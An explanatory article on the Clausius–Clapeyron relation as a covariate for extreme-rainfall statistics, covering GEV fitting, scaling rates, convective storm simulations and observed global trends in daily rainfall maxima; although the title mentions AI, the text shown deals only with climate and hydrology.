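# Physical scaling relations as covariates for extremes: the Clausius–Clapeyron rainfall relation and the search for a counterpart in AI

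## What does it mean to use a physical quantity to explain changing extremes?

Engineers size storm drains, bridges and dams using estimates of how much rain can fall in a rare storm. They make these estimates by applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a data set, to past records, and they have mostly assumed that the climate stays the same. As the climate warms, many hydrologists instead let the estimates vary with a covariate, a measured quantity such as temperature. Temperature is an attractive covariate because physics links it to moisture in the air independently of rainfall records. Under the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a law of thermodynamics, air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming.

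### The 1-in-100-year storm

Suppose an engineer has 50 years of daily rainfall from a town's gauge and must build a drain for an amount that has only a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any given year. She has to extrapolate, because the record is too short to give that amount directly. The chance that 50 years contain even one day that wet is about 40 percent, and if one did occur, she could not tell from the record whether it was a 1-in-30-year, a 1-in-100-year or a 1-in-500-year day.

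Her first step is to throw most of the data away. She keeps the largest daily amount of each year, which leaves 50 numbers known as block maxima, the block here being a year. The reason for this apparent waste is a theorem. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards the normal distribution, and in much the same way the maxima of large blocks tend, under fairly general conditions, towards a single family of curves, almost regardless of how the individual days behave. This family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, write it as

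P(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

where P(x) is the probability that the year's maximum does not exceed x. The location parameter μ places the curve: a larger μ means that ordinary annual maxima are larger. The scale parameter σ measures how widely the maxima spread. The shape parameter ξ governs the far tail. If ξ is positive, very large amounts stay possible at any size and their probability falls off slowly; if it is negative, the distribution has a hard upper limit. At zero the formula turns into a simpler one, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail thins out exponentially.

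The amount the engineer wants is the 100-year return level, the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1 in 100. She gets it by setting P(x) to 0.99 and solving for x. For a return period of T years the solution is

z = μ + (σ/ξ) { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

If her fit gives μ = 60 mm, σ = 15 mm and ξ = 0.1, the 100-year return level is 148 mm. With the same location and scale, it would be 129 mm for a shape of zero and 173 mm for a shape of 0.2. Fifty maxima are rarely enough to distinguish these shapes, so analysts use outside knowledge. Philip and colleagues penalise shapes above about 0.4 or below about −0.4 as unphysical. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin, 2025) pooled 181 stations on the western Gulf Coast of the United States and gave them all the same shape, which was required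 to be positive.

### What should the parameters depend on?

All of this assumes that μ, σ and ξ stayed the same throughout the record and will still be the same when the drain is 40 years old. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the weather varies but its probability distribution does not change. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that human changes to the climate had become too large for water managers to keep assuming stationarity by default. Most design curves still rely on it. Lu and colleagues give the example of NOAA Atlas 14, the rainfall atlas that American engineers widely use.

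Habit is not the only reason. To drop stationarity, an analyst replaces a fixed parameter with a formula, in the simplest case

μ(t) = α + β x(t)

where x(t) is the covariate in year t. She now has to estimate α and β where before she had only μ, and she has the same 50 maxima to do it with. Lu and colleagues point to earlier work on the Gulf Coast that re-estimated rainfall probabilities in a moving window of years, station by station, and found trends that differed between neighbouring places by physically implausible amounts. A changing climate makes the stationary answer wrong, but a short record can make the nonstationary answer worse. Much therefore hangs on the choice of x.

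The easiest covariate to use is the calendar year. Suppose that in the engineer's town the location parameter rose from 60 to 64.2 mm over the 50 years, while the region warmed steadily by 1 °C. One analyst fits a straight line in time and finds a rise of 0.084 mm a year. Another uses temperature and finds a rise of 7 percent per degree. Their curves nearly coincide within the record, and no test on 50 maxima could distinguish them. If the next 50 years bring 2 °C of warming, the temperature fit gives a location parameter of 73.5 mm and the time fit gives 68.4 mm. If the warming stops instead, the temperature fit stays at 64.2 mm while the time fit still rises to 68.4 mm. A trend in time reflects how fast the cause changed during the years of measurement. It has no term for the cause itself, so its projection stays the same when the cause speeds up or stops.

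The climate has not warmed in a straight line. Philip and colleagues note that a linear trend in time misses the accelerating rise in the warming influence of greenhouse gases and depends more heavily on the year the record begins. Their usual covariate is global mean surface temperature (GMST), smoothed over four years to remove fluctuations caused by El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A curved time trend could also follow the warming, but *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) recommends a physically based covariate as simpler.

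Another option is an index that goes up and down with the extremes. *Modeling Multiday Extreme Precipitation Across Eastern Australia* (2024) reports that the best description of changing multiday extremes there included the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure across the Pacific that follows El Niño and its opposite, La Niña. Such an index can make the estimate for a particular year more precise. The Southern Oscillation Index has a physical basis, but no law gives the change in rainfall per unit of the index in advance, so it has to be estimated from each region's rainfall record. Philip and colleagues observe that El Niño's influence is very weak in Europe. Other indices have no physical basis. The number of cars registered in the engineer's town probably rose over the same 50 years and might fit her maxima as well as temperature does, but nobody would expect having fewer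 cars to reduce the rain.

Temperature, unlike the cars, is a physical covariate, meaning that its effect on the extremes follows from a mechanism that scientists know independently of the record of extremes. Lu and colleagues ask for a causal link to extreme rain in the region and, for projection, a covariate that climate models simulate credibly. They chose the concentration of carbon dioxide as a stand-in for long-term warming with less noise from volcanoes and natural swings. For the past record, the choice between carbon dioxide and smoothed GMST hardly matters, since the two have a correlation of 0.93 according to Philip and colleagues.

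A physical mechanism gives the expected sign and rough size of the effect before the data are examined, so a fitted rise of 40 percent per degree would cast doubt on the fit rather than on thermodynamics. It also gives some grounds for extending the relation beyond the temperatures on record, and *A safety factor approach to designing urban infrastructure for dynamic conditions* (2021) defends physical covariates as a guard against unrealistic extrapolation. However, Marra, Koukoula and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting extreme sub-hourly precipitation intensification based on temperature shifts* that the parameters of a standard extreme value distribution do not separate the effect of extra vapour from that of changed air motions. The dependence on temperature is therefore still an empirical fit, however good the reason for choosing temperature, and becomes highly uncertain outside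 the record. This objection is fair, because even with a physically justified covariate, the coefficient is still estimated from 50 noisy maxima unless the analyst imposes it too.

When GMST is a model's only covariate, its coefficient may also absorb the effects of other causes. Philip and colleagues give the example of heat extremes in India, where air pollution and irrigation matter as much as global warming does.

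### Scaling rates

Hydrologists usually express the link between temperature and heavy rain as a scaling rate, the percentage change in some measure of extreme rainfall per degree of some temperature. Both the measure and the temperature need to be specified. The measure may be the largest daily total of the year or the amount that only 1 percent of wet hours exceed. The temperature may be the local air temperature, the global average, or the dew point, which is the temperature to which air must cool to become saturated and reflects how much vapour the air contains. If a region warms by 1.5 °C while the globe warms by 1 °C, a 10 percent increase in the region's extremes is 10 percent per degree of global warming but only about 6.6 percent per degree of local warming.

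A constant percentage per degree compounds in the way that interest does. Starting from an amount P₀, a rate r and a warming of ΔT degrees give

P = P₀ (1 + r)^ΔT

which is an exponential curve. At 7 percent per degree, 1 °C adds 7 percent, 3 °C adds 22.5 percent, and the amount doubles after about 10 °C. At 14 percent per degree it doubles after little more than 5 °C. Switanek, Abermann and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging normalized data to improve point-scale estimates of precipitation–temperature scaling rates*, fit a curve of exactly this form, and in their illustration a rate of 8 percent and a month 2 °C above normal give a heaviest rainfall of 116.6 percent of normal. If one plots the logarithm of rainfall against temperature the curve becomes a straight line, and the rate follows from any two points on it:

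r = exp[(ln P₂ − ln P₁)/(T₂ − T₁)] − 1

### Warmer days and warmer decades

The formula does not specify where the two points should come from, which has caused much confusion in the subject. In the following table for an invented station, each cell gives the average temperature of a group of rainy days and the daily rainfall that 1 in 100 of those days exceeds.

| | Cool-season days | Warm-season days |
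|---|---|---|
| Earlier 30 years | 5 °C, 8.0 mm | 15 °C, 30.0 mm |
| Later 30 years | 7 °C, 9.2 mm | 17 °C, 34.3 mm |

Across the top row, rainfall rises from 8 to 30 mm over 10 degrees, or about 14 percent per degree, and the bottom row shows the same rate. This is day-to-day scaling, which compares warmer and cooler days within one climate. Down the right-hand column, rainfall rises from 30 to 34.3 mm over 2 degrees, or about 7 percent per degree, and the left-hand column shows the same rate. This is trend scaling, which compares extremes across years or decades as the climate warms.

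Both figures are correct. The warm season differs from the cool one in more than temperature. It has more thunderstorms, and its air may arrive from a different direction. Comparing across a row treats the effects of all these differences as effects of temperature. Two degrees of warming raises the temperature of both seasons but does not make the cool season like the warm one in these other ways. Using the 14 percent as a forecast would have given 39 mm for the later warm seasons, but the station got 34.3 mm.

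Researchers use day-to-day scaling to learn about climate change mainly because the data are plentiful. One gauge records thousands of rainy days but only one annual maximum a year, and the trend in those maxima is small compared with their variation. Li, Zwiers and colleagues (2019), in *How much information is required to well constrain local estimates*, concluded that estimating the scaling of local extremes precisely would take records many times longer than those that exist. Researchers have therefore used the day-to-day rate, often called "apparent scaling", as a proxy for the long-term trend, often called "climate scaling", as Seawell, Fowler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling of Short-Duration, Summer Rainfall Event Temporal Profiles With Warming*.

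Binning is one of the two main ways to estimate the scaling rate. It sorts the wet days or hours into temperature classes, commonly 2 °C wide, and finds a high percentile of rainfall, such as the 99th, within each class. The slope of a line through the logarithms of those percentiles gives the scaling rate.

Wasko and Sharma (2014) proposed quantile regression to address the limitations of binning in *Quantile regression for investigating scaling of extreme precipitation with temperature*. The method fits one line to all the paired temperatures and rainfall amounts, without dividing them into temperature classes, so that a chosen share of the points, say 99 percent, lies below the line. This makes the result less sensitive than binning to temperature ranges with few data.

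Neither technique solves the problem illustrated by the invented station. In the Upper Colorado River Basin, Switanek and colleagues averaged the heaviest 1 percent of hourly rainfall amounts at each station when the dew point was near 5 °C. The average was 3.60 mm an hour in May, ten times the July average of 0.36 mm. A line fitted to data from both months will therefore partly reflect the time of year. On a scale where 0 means no better than always forecasting the normal amount and 1 means perfect, a model of hourly extremes fitted to raw data from all stations and months scored 0.30. Its best score was 0.66, when it used stations within 50 km and one calendar month at a time. Expressing each observation relative to what is normal for its station and month raised the best score to 0.71.

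Sun, Zwiers and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of intra-annual and long-term trend scaling of extreme precipitation*, tested the proxy directly. Real records are too short for this, so they used 35 simulations of North America from a Canadian regional climate model, enough to estimate both rates well at every point on the map. For the day-to-day rate, they binned the simulated rainfall by temperature. For the trend rate, they took the change in the median annual maximum between 1951–2000 and 2051–2100, on the logarithmic scale of the formula above, and divided it by the warming between those periods. The two rates differed in size, and places with a high day-to-day rate did not generally have a high trend rate. This held for every rainfall duration they tried, and for dew point as well as air temperature. Within the simulated climate, then, the day-to-day rate was not a reliable guide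 to the long-term change. The result comes from a single model, and simulated storms can differ from real ones.

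## Why does warmer air lead to about seven percent more rain per degree?

The 7 percent in the Clausius–Clapeyron relation is an increase in water vapour, unlike the scaling rates that Sun and colleagues compared. Heavy rain increases by 7 percent per degree only if several other features of the storm stay the same.

### The rate for vapour

Water in a closed container loses molecules to the vapour above it and regains others from that vapour. The two flows balance when the vapour reaches the saturation vapour pressure, e_s. Adding air to the container barely changes e_s, so air does not literally "hold" vapour, as is often said. Warming the water raises e_s because more molecules then have enough energy to escape.

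Émile Clapeyron worked out the size of the change in 1834 by imagining a heat engine that runs on water vapour, and Rudolf Clausius completed the formula in 1850. In the engine, one kilogram of water evaporates at temperature T + dT and pressure e_s + de_s, then condenses at the slightly lower temperature T and pressure e_s. Evaporation takes up an amount of heat L. The engine's work is the pressure difference multiplied by the volume v of the vapour. An ideal engine running between two temperatures this close turns the fraction dT/T of its heat into work, so

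v de_s = L dT/T

At everyday pressures vapour behaves almost as an ideal gas, and a kilogram of it fills the volume v = R_v T/e_s. (The volume of the liquid is tens of thousands of times smaller and can be ignored.) Putting this into the equation and dividing by e_s gives the Clausius–Clapeyron relation in its usual form:

d ln(e_s)/dT = L/(R_v T²)

The left-hand side is the fractional increase in saturation vapour pressure per degree. On the right, L is the latent heat of vaporisation, the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and R_v is the gas constant of water vapour, 461.5 joules per kilogram per kelvin. T is the temperature in kelvins (K), which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15, so a rise of one kelvin is the same as a rise of one degree Celsius. At 15 °C the formula gives 2,470,000/(461.5 × 288.15²), or 0.064, which is 6.4 percent per degree.

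| Temperature | L (million joules per kg) | e_s (hectopascals) | Increase per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 2.50 | 6.1 | 7.3% |
| 15 °C | 2.47 | 17.0 | 6.4% |
| 30 °C | 2.43 | 42.4 | 5.7% |

The percentage falls as the temperature rises, because T² grows and L shrinks a little. The absolute increase still grows, from 0.4 hectopascals per degree at 0 °C to 2.4 at 30 °C. Hydrologists usually give the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate as 6 to 7 percent per degree, which fits temperatures between about 5 and 25 °C. Assuming a constant 7 percent introduces little error over a few degrees, but from 0 to 30 °C it would multiply e_s by 7.6, when the true factor is 6.9.

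At 15 °C, one degree of warming raises the absolute temperature by only about a third of a percent, but its effect is 6.4 percent because evaporation takes a great deal of energy. The ratio of that energy to the thermal energy of the vapour, L/(R_v T), is about 18.5 at this temperature, and it multiplies the third of a percent.

### From vapour to rain

Saturation sets only the upper limit on vapour. Relative humidity is the actual vapour pressure as a share of e_s. If it stays at 75 percent while e_s rises by 7 percent, the actual vapour pressure also rises by 7 percent, but if it falls to 72 percent, the rise is only 2.7 percent. *Water Cycle Changes*, by Douville, Raghavan and colleagues, a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report, describes constant relative humidity as a fair approximation for the globe but not necessarily for a region. The oceans supply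 much of the moisture that falls on land and are warming more slowly than the land, so the relative humidity of air over land tends to fall.

Moist air has to rise to make rain. A mountain or a front may force it up, or it may rise because it is warmer than its surroundings. The pressure drops as the air rises, so the air expands and cools until it becomes saturated at the cloud base. Above that height, vapour condenses with every metre of ascent. Near the tropopause, the top of the weather layer, the air is so cold that almost no vapour remains. Some of the drops and ice crystals evaporate or drift away before they reach the ground.

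O'Gorman (2015), in *Precipitation extremes under climate change*, puts these steps into one equation for the surface rain rate P in an extreme event:

P ≈ −ε { ω(p) S(T, p) }

S measures how quickly vapour condenses out of saturated air as it rises. It is the change in saturation specific humidity (the grams of vapour in a kilogram of saturated air) per unit of pressure p, along the path of temperatures that the rising air follows, and it depends only on temperature and pressure. The updraught speed ω is the rate at which the air's pressure changes. It is negative for rising air, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The braces denote a sum over all layers of the atmosphere up to the tropopause, weighted by mass, which gives the net condensation in the column. The precipitation efficiency ε is the share of that condensed water that reaches the ground as rain.

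Warming can change heavy rain through any of the three factors. O'Gorman calls the effect of a change in S the thermodynamic contribution, the effect of a change in ω the dynamical contribution, and the effect of a change in ε the microphysical contribution, because it concerns the behaviour of drops and ice crystals. For small changes, the percentage change in heavy rain is the sum of these three contributions.

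A simplified storm shows where the CC rate enters. Suppose that the same mass of air, M kilograms per second, rises through each square metre at every height, and that no vapour is left at the top. Summing S from top to bottom then gives the saturation specific humidity at the surface, q_s, and the equation shrinks to

P ≈ ε M q_s

At 15 °C and sea-level pressure, q_s is about 10.5 grams per kilogram. If M is 1 (an updraught of a little under one metre per second near the ground) and the efficiency ε is 0.7, the storm yields about 26.5 mm of rain an hour. At 16 °C, with M and ε unchanged, it yields about 28.3 mm. A 6 percent weaker updraught would cancel nearly all of that gain.

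For rain to follow the CC rate, the efficiency and the updraught must both stay fixed, but that is not quite enough. Abbott, Cronin and Beucler (2019), in *Convective dynamics and the response of precipitation extremes to warming*, list three assumptions under which the thermodynamic contribution equals the CC rate. The upward flow of mass must be constant from the surface to the tropopause, saturated air at the tropopause must contain almost no vapour, and temperature must fall with height as it does in rising saturated air. The last two are good approximations in the tropics, but the first is not, because real updraughts draw in air at many levels and are much stronger at some heights than at others.

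The shape of the updraught matters because warming increases S fastest high in the atmosphere. Abbott and colleagues calculated the thermodynamic contribution for a range of hypothetical updraughts. It ranged from 3 percent per degree, for ascent concentrated near the bottom of a storm in a warm climate, to nearly 11 percent, for ascent concentrated near the top in a cold one. The law for vapour alone therefore does not determine how fast rain increases, even if storms become no stronger or more efficient.

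### What simulated storms do

Researchers have examined the three contributions in simulations of a simplified atmosphere where only convection produces rain. The air loses heat by radiation, and thunderstorms replace it with heat from the surface. After a few weeks of simulated time, the heating balances the cooling, a state called radiative-convective equilibrium. The simulated region has no mountains or continents, and air that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Its grid cells are only a few kilometres wide, small enough for storms to form and die out on their own.

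Global climate models have grid cells about 100 km wide and represent thunderstorms with approximate formulas, so they simulate extreme tropical rainfall poorly. *Intensification of Precipitation Extremes with Warming in a Cloud-Resolving Model* (Muller, O'Gorman and Back, 2011) discusses earlier work in which the increase in these extremes ranged from 1.3 to 30 percent per degree across one set of global models. Most of the spread came from differences in the updraughts they simulated.

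Muller and colleagues simulated a square of ocean 1,024 km on a side, once with a sea surface temperature of 300 K (27 °C) and once with 305 K. The rain rate that only 1 in 10,000 readings exceeded, counting dry places as well as wet ones, rose by 7.4 percent per degree for daily rain and 7.6 percent for hourly rain. Both numbers are the total change divided by five. As compound rates, the form used for scaling rates, they are about 6.5 percent. Less extreme rain increased more slowly, with the hourly rate that 1 in 100 readings exceeded rising by only 3.5 percent per degree.

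The thermodynamic contribution alone would have raised the most extreme rates by about 9 percent per degree, but changes in the updraughts offset part of this. The peak speed of the updraughts increased high up, where little vapour is left to condense, while ascent weakened lower down, where S is large. Efficiency was about 80 percent for daily extremes and 70 percent for hourly ones, and it hardly changed with warming.

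Storms in the real tropics often gather into large clusters, which a small simulated region cannot contain. Abbott and colleagues therefore simulated a channel 12,288 km long and 192 km wide, in which the storms collected into moist bands with dry air between them. They ran the simulation at six sea surface temperatures from 280 to 305 K. The thermodynamic contribution stayed very close to the CC rate over the whole range. The dynamical contribution added between 0 and about 2 percent per degree. Efficiency was around 50 percent and rose and fell by similarly small amounts, possibly because of chance variation between samples.

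The thermodynamic contribution follows the CC rate even though the updraughts in the channel were far from constant with height. Abbott and colleagues attribute this to which columns count as extreme. The columns with the most condensation are those where ascent happens to be strongest at the heights where S is large. In a warmer climate, S remains large to greater heights, and ascent in the heaviest storms also peaks higher. Condensation in these storms stays at about half of what would occur if the updraught kept its peak speed from the surface to the tropopause. Because this fraction barely changes with temperature, total condensation still grows at about the same rate as q_s. This result comes from simulations and nobody has derived it from first principles, though it also appeared in smaller domains and with other treatments of turbulence and cloud particles.

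The same shift in height keeps the dynamical contribution small. At the level of strongest ascent, air rose up to 5 percent faster per degree of warming. But this level was higher in the warmer runs, and the air there was thinner by up to 3 percent per degree. Condensation depends on the mass of rising air, which changed much less than the air's speed.

How efficiency changes with warming is less settled. O'Gorman reports that below about 295 K (22 °C) it can change substantially, and that the scaling rate then depends on the period over which the rain is added up. Abbott and colleagues found no such strong effect in their cold runs. They suspect this is because their model treats cloud particles simply, with the fall speed of rain and snow increasing only slowly as the climate warms.

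The simulations described so far all have an ocean at the bottom, which keeps the air near the surface humid. In *Dependence of convective precipitation extremes on near-surface relative humidity*, van der Drift and O'Gorman (2024) tested the effect of drier air by making the surface release water less readily, as plants do when they close their pores. They also warmed the surface so that the air higher up kept the same temperature. Across five simulations, relative humidity near the surface fell from 75 to 44 percent, and the average of the heaviest 0.1 percent of rain rates fell from 34.5 to 19.2 mm an hour.

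Only a small part of this drop was thermodynamic. The drier air raised the cloud base, which left slightly less vapour to condense but also weakened the updraughts in the lower atmosphere. More of the rain also evaporated as it fell, which van der Drift and O'Gorman count as a substantial loss of efficiency. They put the overall effect at 1.9 percent less rain for each percentage-point drop in relative humidity. At that rate, a drop of three or four points would cancel the gain from one degree of warming. Relative humidity can affect two of the three factors in O'Gorman's equation, although it does not appear in the equation itself. An analyst who replaced air temperature with dew point would correct for the missing vapour but not for the weaker updraughts or the extra evaporation.

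The simulations therefore support a rate near 7 percent over tropical oceans, with most of the increase coming from the moisture term. Outside the tropics, the evidence comes mainly from global models. They are more reliable there because most of the extremes are caused by fronts and cyclones, which the models simulate reasonably well. In the models that O'Gorman reviews, extreme daily rain outside the tropics increases by about 6 percent per degree of global warming, and updraughts contribute little to the increase. He does not trust these models for places and seasons where large clusters of thunderstorms matter, such as parts of the middle latitudes in summer.

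The physical basis for using temperature as a covariate is much stronger for one factor in the equation than for the other two. Even the sign of the dynamical contribution is uncertain in general. Condensation releases heat that can strengthen an updraught, which is one proposed reason why some short downpours seem to intensify with warming faster than the CC rate. O'Gorman points out that warming can also make the atmosphere more stable, which works against stronger updraughts.

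### Why average rainfall rises more slowly

Total rainfall over the Earth increases by much less than 7 percent per degree because it is limited by how fast the atmosphere can lose heat. When vapour condenses, it releases the latent heat it absorbed during evaporation, and the atmosphere must radiate this heat away. Averaged over the globe and a year, the latent heat released by rain and snow must equal the heat the atmosphere loses by infrared radiation, minus the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it gains by direct contact with the surface.

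Douville and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere loses 176 to 194 watts per square metre as infrared radiation. Absorbed sunlight replaces a little over 80 of those watts, and heat from contact with the surface replaces about 20. Latent heat supplies the remaining 80 or so, which is the amount released by condensing about 2.9 mm of water a day. For rainfall to increase by 7 percent per degree of warming, the atmosphere would need to lose nearly 6 more watts per square metre for each degree. A warmer atmosphere radiates more, but it also contains more vapour, which absorbs more sunlight. The net cooling therefore grows by only about 2 watts per square metre per degree, enough for 2 to 3 percent more rain. Muller and colleagues credit this argument to Allen and Ingram (2002) and Held and Soden (2006), among others.

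The 2 to 3 percent is the response to temperature alone. Greenhouse gases also directly reduce the atmosphere's net cooling within days, before the surface has warmed, and this suppresses some rainfall. Dark particles such as soot have a similar effect because they absorb sunlight in the air. With these fast effects included, Douville and colleagues give a very likely range of 1 to 3 percent per degree for the increase in global rainfall. The increase depends on the cause of the temperature change as well as its size. In the simulations they cite, rainfall changes by about 1.4 percent per degree when the cause is greenhouse gases and by about 2.8 percent when it is sulphate particles, which mostly cool the surface and have little direct effect on the atmosphere's energy budget.

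The amount of vapour in the air therefore grows by a larger percentage than rainfall does, so an average water molecule stays in the air longer. The large-scale overturning of the tropical atmosphere also has to slow down, because each kilogram of rising air carries more vapour and rainfall does not increase enough to match.

A single storm does not have to balance its energy budget by radiation. The simplified storm with 26.5 mm of rain an hour releases about 18,000 watts of heat per square metre, roughly 200 times the global average. Air movements spread this heat over a far larger area, where it can radiate away slowly, and bring in vapour from well outside the storm. The global limit applies to total rainfall and does not determine how much of it falls in the heaviest events.

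Muller and colleagues tested this by repeating their warm simulation with radiative cooling held at the values from the cooler one. In the original pair of simulations, average rainfall had risen by 4 to 5 percent per degree, more than in global models, partly because they had warmed the sea without adding carbon dioxide. With the cooling fixed, it rose by less than 0.8 percent. Daily extremes still increased by 5.6 percent per degree, about three quarters of their earlier rate. Fixing the cooling did affect the extremes, since updraughts weakened at every height and the extremes increased much less than surface vapour, which rose by 9 percent. It rained about as often as before, but a decrease in lighter rain largely offset the increase in heavier rain. The intensities at which rain decreased had supplied 40 percent of all the rain in the cooler climate.

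## Have heavy rainfall extremes risen at that rate as the planet warmed?

Averaged over the world's long gauge records, the largest daily rainfall of the year has risen by about 6 to 8 percent for each degree of global warming, which is roughly the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. That average includes regions where extremes have risen twice as fast and others where they have fallen. It would be lower if calculated per degree of land warming instead of global warming. There is much less long-term evidence on downpours lasting an hour or less.

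### Daily rain at thousands of gauges

Westra, Alexander and Zwiers (2013), in *Global increasing trends in annual maximum daily precipitation*, gathered annual maxima from 8,326 land gauges, each with more than 30 years of data between 1900 and 2009. They first looked for trends without using temperature. They used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of years in a record and identifies an upward trend if the later year had the larger maximum much more often than the earlier year did. Maxima rose at 64 percent of the gauges and fell at 36 percent. The rise was statistically significant at 8.6 percent of gauges, compared with about 2.5 percent expected by chance, and the fall was significant at 2.0 percent.

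Westra and colleagues then fitted a GEV distribution at each gauge, with a location parameter that varies linearly with GMST. The median increase in extreme rainfall was 7.7 percent per degree of global warming, and 10 percent of gauges had a significant positive link with temperature. Neighbouring gauges often catch the same storm, so their results are not independent. To allow for this, the team resampled the years at random 1,000 times, keeping each year's measurements together. This removes the link with temperature but preserves the correlation between neighbouring gauges. None of the resampled data sets had a share of significant increases close to the observed 10 percent.

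Sun, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in *A global, continental, and regional analysis of changes in extreme precipitation* (2021), with data up to 2018 and better coverage of China and Russia. They kept only the 7,293 gauges with data for at least 70 percent of the years since 1950. The median rate was 6.6 percent per degree for the largest daily total and 5.7 percent for the largest five-day total.

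O'Gorman used HadEX2, a gridded data set built from gauge records. In each grid cell he fitted a straight line to the annual maxima against GMST, without assuming a GEV distribution. He took the median slope in each 15-degree band of latitude and averaged these medians, weighting each by the area of its band.

| Study | Period | Temperature used | Rise per degree (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
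| Westra and colleagues | 1900–2009 | Global | 7.7%; 7.0% weighted by area |
| Sun and colleagues | 1950–2018 | Global | 6.6% (5.1 to 8.2); 6.1% weighted by area |
| Sun and colleagues, 1,974 longest records | 1900–2018 | Global | 5.5% (4.8 to 7.5) |
| O'Gorman, all latitudes | 1901–2010 | Global | 8% (5 to 10) |
| O'Gorman, tropics | 1901–2010 | Latitude band | 9% (6 to 14) |
| O'Gorman, outside the tropics | 1901–2010 | Latitude band | 4% (2 to 5) |

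The agreement among the four global figures shows that the choice of statistical method hardly matters, but the figures are not independent confirmations because the three studies share many of the same gauges. Westra and colleagues also split their data by period and found 5.9 percent per degree for 1900–1959 and 7.2 percent for 1960–2009. A covariate that follows the real cause should give similar rates in both periods, so this counts in favour of temperature. The early estimate is weak, however, because 5.8 percent of its 1,947 gauges had a significant positive link with temperature and 3.0 percent had a significant negative one.

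Extremes have fallen at a third of all gauges, but this is weak evidence against a common rate because random variation in the weather would produce about that many declines. In the engineer's town from the first section, the location parameter rose by 4.2 mm over 50 years. With a scale of 15 mm and a shape of 0.1, annual maxima have a standard deviation of about 22 mm, and fitting a straight line to 50 of them estimates the total rise with a standard error of about 11 mm. If every gauge had this true trend, about 35 percent of them would still show a decline.

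For the same reason, the number of gauges with significant increases depends on how long the records are. Among the 1,974 longest records, Sun and colleagues found significant increases at 17.1 percent of gauges over 1900–2018 but at about half as many over 1950–2018. In all 1,000 artificial data sets they generated from their fitted distributions, there were fewer significant increases when the data ended in 2009 instead of 2018. The growing number of gauges with significant increases therefore probably reflects longer records and does not imply that rain has begun to intensify faster per degree.

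Changes in equipment also introduce errors. Many weather services have replaced manual gauges with automatic ones, and the two types lose different amounts of rain to wind and evaporation. Sun and colleagues accept that the resulting breaks remain in their data but consider them unlikely to bias records worldwide in one direction.

*Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate*, a chapter of the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), projects with high confidence that heavy rain will intensify globally by about 7 percent per degree of global warming. It projects a much larger increase in the frequency of rare events. At 4 °C of warming, events that now occur once in 10 years would be about twice as common, and once-in-50-year events about three times as common. According to the World Meteorological Organization's summary of the report, *Regional trends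 in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report*, heavy rain has become more frequent and intense since the 1950s over most land areas with enough data, and human-induced climate change is "likely the main driver".

### Per degree of which temperature?

For the last two rows of the table, O'Gorman used the same rainfall data as in the row above them but compared the rain in each grid cell with the average temperature of its latitude band, smoothed over nine years. The northern middle and high latitudes have warmed more than the globe, so the same increase in rain gives a lower rate per degree. In the tropics, which have warmed less, the rate is higher. Changing the smoothing period changes both rates, but the tropical rate stays higher.

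If land warms 1.5 times as fast as the globe, a rate of 6.6 percent per degree of global warming equals 4.4 percent per degree of land warming, well below the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate. If the sea surface warms 0.8 times as fast as the globe, the same rate equals about 8.3 percent per degree of sea-surface warming, which is above the CC rate. These warming ratios are illustrative.

Each of these temperatures has advantages. Local air temperature is measured where the storm occurs, but much of the storm's vapour may have evaporated from an ocean far away, so O'Gorman averaged each latitude band over both land and sea. Westra and colleagues chose the global average partly because the temperature at the gauge gives little information about the region that supplied the moisture. A latitude band may also be the wrong match, because extreme rain outside the tropics tends to fall when the air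 is unusually warm and follows average temperatures somewhat closer to the equator. Sun and colleagues consider the choice unresolved. They use GMST so that their results can be compared with other studies and because climate policy refers to it.

This makes the global average a weaker test of the theory. The CC relation applies to the air that feeds a storm, and nobody has a century of temperature measurements of that air for every annual maximum. A rate of 6.6 percent per global degree is compatible with rain following the CC rate, but part of the close match may come from dividing by a global temperature that lies between those of land and sea.

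An engineer can avoid the practical error by using the same temperature, global or regional, for both the scaling rate and the projected warming. If she expects 2 °C of global warming and 3 °C in her own region, a rate of 7 percent per global degree gives 14.5 percent more rain. Applying that rate to the regional 3 °C by mistake would give 22.5 percent.

The higher rate in the tropics is also less certain than the table may suggest. Westra and colleagues had only 59 gauges in the ten-degree band centred on 1°N, compared with thousands in the best-covered northern band. Their rates peaked near the equator but were statistically indistinguishable from zero at 13°S and 11°N. Asadieh and Krakauer (2015), in *Global trends in extreme precipitation*, also found the largest increases in the deep tropics, in both observations and climate models. O'Gorman notes that the pattern within the tropics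 changes with the details of the method.

### Where extremes depart from the average

Regional rates differ widely, even with GMST as the common measure. Sun and colleagues estimated the median rates below for the largest daily total of each year from 1950 to 2018.

| Region | Gauges | Change per degree of global warming |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern central Asia | 106 | +17.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 163 | +13.0% |
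| Northern Europe | 1,988 | +8.8% |
| Central North America | 270 | +8.7% |
| East Asia | 599 | +5.5% |
| Mediterranean | 343 | +2.3% |
| Southern Australia | 75 | −2.2% |

Some of this spread is chance, since a region with 75 gauges has far less data than the whole world. Some of it arises because the rates are calculated per degree of global warming, so a region that warms twice as fast as the globe would show 14 percent per global degree if its rain extremes rose 7 percent per degree of local warming. Sun and colleagues think that differences in regional warming are probably the most important cause. Neither explanation is enough for the Russian Arctic, where significant increases (11.6 percent of gauges) and significant decreases (17.9 percent) were both more common than expected by chance.

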